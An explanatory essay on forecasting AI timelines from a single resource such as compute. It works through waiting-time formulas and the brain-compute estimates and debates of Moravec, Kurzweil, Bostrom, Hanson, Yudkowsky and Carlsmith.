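# Forecasting AI timelines from a single resource: brain compute, energy and trend lines

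## How a forecast from one resource is built

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, usually the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Some forecasters survey experts. Others pick one measurable quantity, estimate how much of it human-level AI would need, and ask when machines will have that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in the 1980s, starting from the brain's computing power. Ajeya Cotra did the same in a 2020 report known as Biological Anchors, starting from the computation it might take to train a model as capable as a brain.

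To make a single-resource forecast, the forecaster picks a resource that grows along a known trend, sets a requirement (the amount assumed to be enough for the ability in question), and finds the date when the trend reaches it. The requirement often comes from an anchor, a known quantity, typically from biology, that stands in for what AI will need. The forecast also relies on a conversion step, the assumption that a given amount of the resource yields a given level of the ability. The mechanism is the causal process that would make this assumption true, including anything the process needs besides the resource.

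The resource is nearly always computing power, or "compute". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists several decent reasons for this choice in its summary of Cotra's report. Many of the methods behind today's neural networks were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more hardware to run them on. Compute also has a standard unit, unlike "data" and "algorithms".

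### Operations in total and operations per second

Two measures of compute are easy to confuse. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication, and an amount in FLOP counts all the operations a computer performs on a job. FLOP/s is the number it performs each second, so the two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format most developers train with (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). Earlier writers use "operations per second" or "ops" to mean roughly the same as FLOP/s.

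The measure a forecaster needs depends on whether the question is about training a model or running one. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, defines training as the process by which a model learns a task from large, varied datasets. Running a finished model on new input is called inference.

A training run has an end, so its size is measured as a total number of operations (FLOP), called training compute. Erben and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the duration of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips and used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 67 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter (a number learned in training)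 for each token (a word or part of a word), while training takes about six and goes through trillions of tokens.

The natural measure of a running brain's compute is its speed in FLOP/s. To estimate the total compute used to "train" a brain, a forecaster also has to assume what counts as its training.

The numbers are so large that people count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An increase from 10^14 to 10^17 is three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand.

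Forecasts of the resource's growth usually start from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the law's exact meaning is unclear, since people quote different doubling times and Moore was writing about how many components fit on a chip, not how fast it runs. Bostrom suggested keeping the name for the related claim that the computing power an inflation-adjusted dollar buys grows exponentially, which is the version a forecaster needs.

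### The waiting time

If the supply multiplies by the same factor every year, then after *t* years it equals today's amount times that factor to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the requirement and solving for *t* gives

years to wait = log(requirement / amount available now) / log(yearly growth factor)

The two logarithms can use any base, as long as it is the same for both. Suppose the requirement is 1,000 times the current supply, and the supply doubles every year. In base ten, log(1000) is 3 and log(2) is about 0.301, so the wait is 3/0.301, or about 9.97 years. As a check, ten doublings multiply the supply by 1,024, slightly more than required.

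Bostrom's calculation has this form. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and he used two estimates of the brain's computing power, 10^14 and 10^17. Reaching 10^14 takes about six doublings, which is six years if computing power doubles every 12 months and nine if it doubles every 18. Bostrom gave a range of 2004 to 2008. Reaching 10^17 takes sixteen doublings, so 16 or 24 years. His dates were about 2015 and 2024, a year or two later than the formula gives. These dates cover only the hardware, since he dealt with software separately. He also allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use machines of that size.

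If the requirement is wrong by some factor, the forecast date moves by the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of the growth factor. The shift does not depend on the size of the original gap, so at a given growth rate, a tenfold error moves a forecast for ten years ahead by as much as one for fifty years ahead. The table below applies this to three rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, and to two versions of Moore's law.

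| What grows | Yearly factor | Shift from a tenfold error | Shift from a thousandfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Doubling every 12 months | 2 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| Doubling every 18 months | 1.59 | 5 years | 15 years |
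| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 5.8 years | 17 years |

Fast growth in supply makes a forecast date look robust. If supply grows fivefold a year, a forecaster can be wrong about the requirement by a factor of a thousand and miss the date by little more than four years.

An error in the growth rate, by contrast, shifts the date more when the gap is larger. Changing Bostrom's doubling time from 12 to 18 months delays the date for 10^14 operations by three years and the date for 10^17 by eight.

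A made-up requirement of 10^30 FLOP to train a future model shows how much a forecast can depend on the assumed growth rate. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the requirement is 2,000 times larger. At fivefold annual growth, the wait is 4.7 years, or 4.2 to 5.5 years across Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the growth rate (four to six times a year). But this range assumes that spending keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for much of the fivefold growth in compute. If budgets stopped growing and developers had only better chips to rely on, at 1.49-fold growth a year, the wait would be 19 years. The formula also assumes that the growth rate holds for the whole period, and Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

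### A requirement that moves

In everything above, the requirement is one fixed number. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that it can't be. Yudkowsky has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, and the piece is an imagined dialogue between him and a series of forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the general intelligence that people have. He divides the timing of AGI into three factors:

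- the compute available over time, which is easy to graph and has grown steadily;
- the state of knowledge about cognition and algorithms over time, which is much harder to measure;
- the compute required to build AGI at each state of knowledge, about which, he writes, "we know almost nothing".

Let C(t) be the compute available in year *t*, K(t) the state of knowledge in that year, and R(K) the compute people with knowledge K need to build AGI. AGI becomes feasible in the first year when C(t) is at least R(K(t)). A single-resource forecaster plots C(t) and replaces R(K(t)) with a constant.

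R should fall over time, because researchers find methods that need less of the resource and seldom forget them. Meanwhile, C rises. Both lines could still flatten out before they meet, so the argument also requires R to fall to a level that C can reach. Yudkowsky expects this because human brains already solve the problem, which shows that it is solvable. He is therefore willing to predict that AGI will arrive eventually, though he calls this the way to bet and grants that it isn't logically necessary.

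A trend in supply doesn't give a year without a good estimate of the requirement. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every eighteen months. Someone who knew the law was true still couldn't say when the Earth would be destroyed, because nobody knows what the minimum is today. Similarly, if a forecaster knows that the supply of compute will double every year but can only place the requirement between a hundred and a billion times today's supply, the wait could be anywhere from 7 to 30 years, and a better graph of the supply won't narrow that range.

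The obvious repair is to give the requirement a trend of its own. If it falls by a constant factor each year, the waiting time becomes

years to wait = log(requirement / amount available now) / (log(yearly growth factor) + log(yearly fall in requirement))

where "requirement" is now the amount that today's methods would need. Forecasters often do the same sum with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a reference year. The author of Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. For the made-up 10^30 FLOP, tenfold cuts the wait from 4.7 years to 1.9. Twofold gives 3.3 years and fiftyfold 1.4.

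That guess rests on thin data, as its author says. One common method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line, often through a handful of points. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), this method gives estimates of the yearly fall in required compute that range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

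There is also some evidence that the requirement doesn't follow its own trend line. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, whereas most of the other improvements they tested gave small gains that stayed the same at every size. If this holds generally, knowledge and compute aren't independent, because a better method lowers the requirement a lot only for developers who already have a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that the measured rate of progress depends on the comparison, and can look exponential against one older algorithm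 and zero against another. Their experiments were small, though, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

All these measurements concern abilities that some model already has. For an ability that no machine has shown yet, a forecaster might borrow the slope of the line from past cases, but has to use an anchor to set its height.

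### Estimates and bounds

A forecaster can treat a figure for the resource requirement as an estimate, an upper bound or a lower bound, and each use supports a different claim. An estimate is a best guess, about as likely to be too low as too high, and it gives a middle date. An upper bound is an amount that would be enough by some method, even if a method that needs less is found later, and it gives a latest date. A lower bound is an amount below which no method will work, and it gives an earliest date.

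Bostrom's two brain figures are bounds on the computing power needed to simulate a brain. He got 10^17 by counting every signal at every synapse (the junctions between neurons) as if none were redundant, and reasoned that the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower. The 10^14 came from Moravec, who scaled up from the retina. A machine that works differently from a brain may need a different amount. Yudkowsky argues that a skilled enough builder could make a mind as capable as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. Part of his case is that chips can carry out a billion sequential steps per second and neurons only a hundred or so. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one. If he is right, the brain's figure is not a lower bound on the computing power AGI needs, though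 it could still be an upper bound.

The gap between two bounds converts into years just as an error does. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue proposes that AGI is unlikely while the best supercomputers perform only ten million operations per second, and that it would be surprising not to have it once they perform ten quintillion (10^19). Both bounds may well be right, but they are twelve orders of magnitude apart, and a supply of compute that doubles every year takes forty years to cross that range.

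Holden Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* distinguishes estimates from bounds by what a model includes. As Karnofsky understands them, climate models try to cover every major influence on temperature, so their output is a best guess at the temperature. Cotra's framework omits factors that are almost certain to matter, so he uses it to say by when it would be surprising not to have transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution). Her central question is when a developer could afford to train one giant model by brute force, which Epoch AI describes as a possible "soft upper bound". That much compute would probably be enough, and less might do. The bound is soft because developers also need researchers, experiments and, as Karnofsky stresses, some way to give the model an enormous number of tries at the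 task.

Upper and lower bounds also fail for different reasons. An upper bound remains valid as methods improve, because an amount that was enough is still enough. A lower bound calculated for today's methods can fail, because next year's methods may need less. Missing ingredients, such as suitable training data, can only cause delay, so they can make a "by this date" forecast wrong but not a "not before this date" forecast.

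## Moravec and Kurzweil on brain-equivalent hardware

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec based his forecast on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement in an image, as robot-vision programs do, so he could count the instructions a computer needs for the same job and scale up to the whole brain. He measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program, and for estimates this rough it can be treated as one operation.

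### From the retina to the brain

About a million nerve fibres leave the human retina. Each carries the result for one patch of the image, showing how the light there differs from its surroundings or from a moment ago. The retina gets through about ten such images a second, and Moravec found that a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. So matching the retina takes

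1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec therefore multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing power, 1,000 MIPS, by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10^14 instructions per second. Some later estimates are many thousands of times higher.

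An advantage of this method is that it does not require knowing what goes on inside a neuron. When one reader objected that protein filaments within neurons might also compute, Moravec replied that the retina's output already reflects everything its cells do, however they do it. The doubtful step is multiplying the retina estimate by 100,000, which treats the rest of the brain as if it were more retina.

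Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. But he had no separate measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. If his brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

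Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 could buy from 1900 onward. This number doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. On that trend, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

The forecast date depends heavily on the $1,000 price. Moravec expected supercomputers to pass 100 million MIPS within a decade, but thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches AI timelines, didn't see why he set the price threshold so low. A $1,000 brain that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour. She estimated that a machine that could replace a worker on $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million. Computing was getting ten times cheaper roughly every four years,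 so accepting a price a thousand times higher brings the date forward by about twelve years.

### A forecast that moved with the budget

Moravec had been making versions of this forecast since the 1970s, and he described how it changed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). The table combines that account with his 1998 paper and a 2009 article that Grace quotes.

| When | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | When it would be ready |
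|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years into a crash programme |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |
| 2009 | 10^14 | A home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

In 1988 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. A decade later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold. Over the whole period his estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold, which takes less than seven years to make up if computing power doubles annually. The price he assumed people would pay for the hardware fell by a factor of more than a million, which takes over twenty years to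 make up. The change in assumed price therefore moved his forecast date much more than the change in his brain estimate.

Moravec's dates for hardware are also easy to confuse with his dates for AI. His 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicts that a $10 million supercomputer will reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and Yudkowsky treats this as a prediction of strong AI in about 2010. But in the preface to his 1998 book, Moravec wrote that *Mind Children* had scheduled humanlike performance for $10,000 computers in forty years, which means about 2028. The 1998 book again gave forty years, this time for $1,000 computers. He expected four generations of robots, each lasting a decade, with abilities like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He got this schedule by matching each animal's brain to the rising power of computers, so the dates for the robots' abilities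 also came from hardware.

### Hanson asks what else AI needs

Moravec argued for the conversion step from history. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but AI researchers' machines stayed at about 1 MIPS as each researcher had less and less money to spend on them. *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter summary, traces the decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. He argued that AI stalled during those thirty years. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines soon began to read print, recognise speech and drive across the country.

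The economist Robin Hanson challenged this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of exchanges in the same journal. He asked whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed AI up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depended on the best machine that any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show that this machine had not become more powerful either. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a powerful parallel computer, before 1990.

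Moravec had used one in 1992, when he spent a sabbatical trying half a dozen ways to fit a robot-mapping program onto 4,096 of its processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. As for firing people, he calculated that giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of AI sites would give each of them a hundred times the power, "about a seven year advantage", but the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that the remaining sites would still be better off. He asked whether Moravec endorsed the plan, since by Moravec's logic progress would speed up even after such a cut.

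Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of fields. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had all improved as computers got faster, but many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they expected processing power to limit progress there. They chose problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge still to be encoded. If they were right, faster machines would not help much with those problems. Moravec's examples may therefore have tracked hardware because they came from fields where researchers already expected processing power to be the limit.

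Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach intelligence by reproducing only conscious thought. Most human intuition is unconscious, he said, and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether acquiring that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given 100 trillion operations per second overnight. He claimed only that computing power was the factor setting the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

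Four days later he sent a small model. In it, a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, and the workstation provides 100 MIPS in the first year. The price of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times what the first workstation provides, or about twenty doublings.

| Researchers | Computing power for each, compared with the workstation | Year in which the hardware is sufficient |
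|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Firing 99 per cent of the researchers and giving their computers to the rest gains only six years, because a hundredfold increase in power is fewer than seven doublings. Moravec left out the fired researchers' salaries, which would gain up to another year. He added that each scenario works only if the remaining researchers make all the necessary discoveries in the time available. He doubted that ten people could do it, writing that a lot of progress depends on luck and that luck depends on having enough lottery tickets.

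That condition introduces a second resource, and Hanson said what the model needed to handle it. Moravec had to say how many steps of trial and error AI required, and he needed a "production function", an economist's term for a formula that gives output from inputs. Here the output is successful trials per year and the inputs are computing power and researchers. Let M be the computing power available to each researcher, L the number of researchers, f(M, L) the successful trials they complete in a year, and N the number of trials needed. AI arrives in the first year T for which

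f(M, L), added up over every year until T, is at least N

Moravec's forecast follows M until it reaches the requirement and assumes that the trials will be finished by then. Nobody in the exchange had an estimate of f. Moravec had no estimate of N either, but he suggested it was manageable because evolution had produced intelligence in no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments". Hanson pointed out an odd consequence of leaving f unspecified, which is that if researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop AI research at once and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

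I find Hanson's request the most useful thing in the exchange.

It turns a disagreement about whether hardware matters into a quantity that somebody could try to measure. Wlodzislaw Duch, a physicist who also commented, made a similar point using Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but achieved little. Duch thought speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec replied that scale still mattered more than most AI researchers thought. He said a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while he estimated that computers had been short by a factor of a hundred million.

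### Other ways to scale up

Anders Sandberg, another commentator, questioned the step from retina to brain. He noted that the retina is highly optimised and flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He also preferred to count neurons. The retina has about 10^8 and the brain 10^11 to 10^12, which makes the brain equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 retinas rather than Moravec's 100,000. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but at 1,000 MIPS per retina, his neuron counts give 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is 10 to 100 times less than Moravec's figure.

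His second method gave a higher total of 10^16 instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons, with each column connected to 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. He then assumed 100 spikes a second per link and one instruction per spike.

Sandberg's highest total is 10,000 times his lowest, and Moravec's falls between them. Hardware would take about 13 years to get from the lowest total to the highest if computing power doubled every year, and about 20 years if it doubled every 18 months.

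Moravec defended scaling by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice as large, so natural selection should maximise computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He rejected counting spikes because a circuit's organisation can greatly change how much useful computation a given amount of switching produces. He also admitted that the retina might not be representative. It may be unusually dense in computation, because vision is so important and the tissue has to be thin and transparent, which would make his figure too high. But evolution may have done better elsewhere in the brain, where those constraints don't apply, which would make it too low.

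### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of forecast with a different anchor and a steeper trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he counted connections between neurons:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's. Kurzweil called his figure conservatively high and said that even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years.

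He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 had bought for 49 machines across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. The doubling time had fallen from three years before 1950 to one year by 2001. He fitted this formula:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000, roughly one brain. His other dates come from the same curve: a brain for one cent around 2037, the human race's 2 × 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 around 2049, and the human race for one cent around 2059. The formula also implies that the doubling time shrinks, from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049.

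Kurzweil did have a mechanism in mind for the curve. He gave the equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the spending on computing. He assumed that

- V is proportional to W, so better knowledge gives cheaper computing;
- W grows at a rate proportional to N × V, so more computing gives faster learning;
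- N itself grows exponentially.

With constant spending, the first two assumptions make W grow exponentially, because knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to its current level. Adding the third makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, and it matches the upward bend in his data. He also showed that a stronger feedback, with knowledge growing at a rate proportional to W squared, would make knowledge infinite at a finite date. He set that case aside because matter and energy seem to be finite and the past data fit a double exponential.

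Researchers do not appear in these equations. Computing and money produce knowledge directly, at a rate fixed by a constant.

Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain's design, and expected blood-cell-sized robots to be scanning brains from the inside by 2030. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument, the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, models of the brain would follow closely behind, and a machine would therefore pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning it would be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation. AI Impacts points out that he showed software would develop fast in some sense, but never measured that progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware.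 So he calculated a date for the hardware but not for the software.

Kurzweil set the date of the Singularity, a transformation too deep and rapid for present-day people to comprehend, at 2045. He projected that by the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend $10^12 a year on computers. Each year's new computers would then add 10^26 calculations per second, about as many as all human brains together perform. By the mid-2040s, the yearly addition would be a billion times greater. AI Impacts could not see why this second level of computing would transform the world if the first would not. A billion times the capacity of all human brains might serve as an upper bound, but there is no particular reason to think the Singularity requires that amount.

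### Yudkowsky's objection

Kurzweil's curve passes one brain per $1,000 in 2023 and continues for decades. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recalls questioning this after a talk Kurzweil gave in about 2004. His reasoning was that once machines are as intelligent as people, faster chips will make them think faster. At thousands of times human speed, they could spend thousands of subjective years developing new computing technology in one calendar year. He asked whether progress would then depart from the curve, which is plotted against calendar years.

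Kurzweil replied to Yudkowsky that faster research by AIs is exactly what will keep Moore's law on track. Yudkowsky was unpersuaded because he thinks human thought produces Moore's law, so nobody should expect the trend to continue unchanged once something very different is doing the thinking.

Kurzweil's answer is defensible if each doubling takes more research than the last, because a growing research effort may then be needed just to maintain the trend. His curve also includes some acceleration, but little compared with the change in who does the research. Between 2023 and 2049, a $1,000 computer on his curve becomes ten billion times as powerful, while the doubling time falls only from 11 months to 8. For that to happen, computers would have to become harder to improve almost exactly as fast as the machines became better at improving them. Kurzweil gave no reason to expect this. The constant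 in his equations describes a century in which people did the research and used computers as tools, and it need not stay the same when computers become the researchers.

In his essay, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom one year would be like a millennium. Yet he bases his predictions for 2049 and 2059 on a curve fitted to the twentieth century, when no such scientists existed.

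The objection applies only to his forecasts for the period after the first brain-equivalent machine, not to his date for that machine, since people would still be doing the research until then.

### The dates and the record

Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over ten trillion operations per second. This met his 1988 requirement six years early and for less than the $10 million he had allowed. Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year, and also considers the forecast nearly exact. The $1,000 machine took longer, as Moravec expected. Grace converted his 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which would have cost around $90,000 at her 2015 prices. If prices kept falling tenfold every four years, the cost would have reached $1,000 in about 2023.

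Kurzweil's 2001 formula overestimated the growth in computing per dollar. It gives a 220,000-fold gain between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times the 11,200-fold gain he reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where he puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. The scale of the new book's price chart stops at 10^12 calculations per second per dollar, so $1,000 bought at most 10^15 in 2023, a twentieth of what he had said a brain needs. At one doubling every sixteen months, closing that gap takes nearly six more years. The forecast is still respectable over two decades, but the supposed acceleration in the growth rate did not continue.

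The AI dates are harder to score. Hardware capable of ten trillion operations per second, Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain, did not bring human-level AI in 2004 or 2010, so if that estimate was right, hardware alone was not enough. Grace argued similarly in 2015 that if Moravec's later estimate was right, enough computing to match a brain already cost about $3 an hour, and "we would already be in the robot revolution" if hardware mattered much more than software.

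A forecaster could have tested the conversion step on smaller brains well before that. By Moravec's conversion, the computer that steered Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van in the 1990s had the mental power of a housefly, and the vehicles his company was building in 2004 had that of a guppy. The van followed roads, whereas a housefly finds food, escapes predators and lands on ceilings. Yudkowsky makes the same point about spiders, arguing that if human-scale hardware were nearly enough for a human-level mind, supercomputers should already have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility.

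By December 2026, AI models had settled famous open problems in mathematics and could finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but no system could do everything that a person can. Moravec's date of about 2028, from his 1988 book, and Kurzweil's 2029 are therefore still open, and neither looks unreasonable. Whether Kurzweil is right will depend partly on the test used. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but in an interview with the podcast network TWiT he set a much harder standard, describing AGI as matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time".

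### Credit for a nearly right date

Karnofsky thinks Moravec deserves more credit than Yudkowsky gives him. In a reply to Yudkowsky, he takes the 1988 forecast to be 2010 to 2020 and points out that Moravec was looking decades ahead, at a technology that had no roadmap and would be far more capable than anything then available. Most people thought it was nowhere close and could be ignored. Karnofsky found the forecast impressive by those standards, even though his own median date for transformative AI was around 2060 at the time of the reply. If AI came sooner, as Yudkowsky expected, the forecast would look better still. Karnofsky adds that a date this good should noticeably raise confidence that the reasoning behind it was valid.

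How much an accurate date should raise confidence in Moravec's method depends on how often bad reasoning would have produced an equally good one. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound method has a 50 per cent chance of landing this close and a worthless one has a 25 per cent chance. Someone who initially gave Moravec's method a 20 per cent chance of being sound should then raise that to 33 per cent. A worthless method's chance of landing this close can't be very small, because people forecasting AI have often said "a few decades" whatever their method, and that may turn out to be right. Moravec also named several dates for several kinds of machine, so a generous judge has some choice about which one to score.

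Checking the steps of Moravec's forecast separately shows two errors that partly cancelled. He expected AI to wait for cheap machines because nobody would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Asked in 1998 why no one would, he replied that there wasn't enough perceived need, and that he was happy to work patiently towards "AI around 2020". Companies have since built enormous data centres for AI, so this assumption made his date too late. He also left out the computing needed for training, which made his date too early. Yet the same paper describes factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would train programs for copying into many robots. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 shows how large both errors were. A single machine running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would need about 12,000 years to do it, while Meta's thousands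 of chips could do it in a couple of months.

Today's AI models were developed without the scanning robots Kurzweil was counting on. In 2024 he said that neural networks with many layers succeeded once computing power and training examples were cheap enough. He had mentioned this route in 2001, along with computers that would learn by reading the world's literature, but he didn't base his forecast date on it.

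Moravec's general claims have held up better than his calculation. He said that AI researchers were badly short of computing power, which many of them did not believe, and that learning would replace hand-written rules as computers became more powerful. Both claims were right, and someone who took them seriously in 1998 would have been better prepared than someone who dismissed the subject. But neither claim depends on the brain performing 10^14 operations per second, or on that much computing power costing $1,000.

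## How many operations per second the brain performs

Moravec put the brain's computing power at 10^14 operations per second, Kurzweil at 2 × 10^16 and Bostrom at up to about 10^17. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and examined the question at much greater length in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition, in six hours.

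He considered four methods, and applied one of them to two parts of the brain.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional (retina) | Programs that do some of the retina's work | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Programs that classify images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply and the physics of erasing information | At most about 10^21 |
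| Communication | How fast information moves around the brain | 10^14 or less by one estimate, 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 by another |

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method. Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes, and a spike that arrives at a synapse makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Whatever else happens inside a cell, he reasons, it can affect a task only by changing the signals that the cell sends. A model that gets the signals right can leave the rest out. The basic calculation is

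10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low figure of one FLOP per spike covers a single addition, in which the strength of the synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for complications, such as the effect building up and fading over some milliseconds.

Much of the difference from older estimates comes from the assumed spike rate. Bostrom assumed 100 spikes per second, while Carlsmith based his lower rate on the energy that spikes use. He cites an estimate that the average in the cortex is 0.16 per second, and a calculation from the same study that 1.8 per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Replacing Bostrom's rate with Carlsmith's lowers an estimate by two to three orders of magnitude.

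A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17. The top of that range is enough for a model that tracks the electric currents through a neuron's membrane every tenth of a millisecond, though he expected many computational neuroscientists to find that much detail unnecessary. He thought learning would fit in the same range and that other kinds of signalling would add little. He started from a simple model and added a similar margin each time, so the agreement between these ranges is not independent support for any of them.

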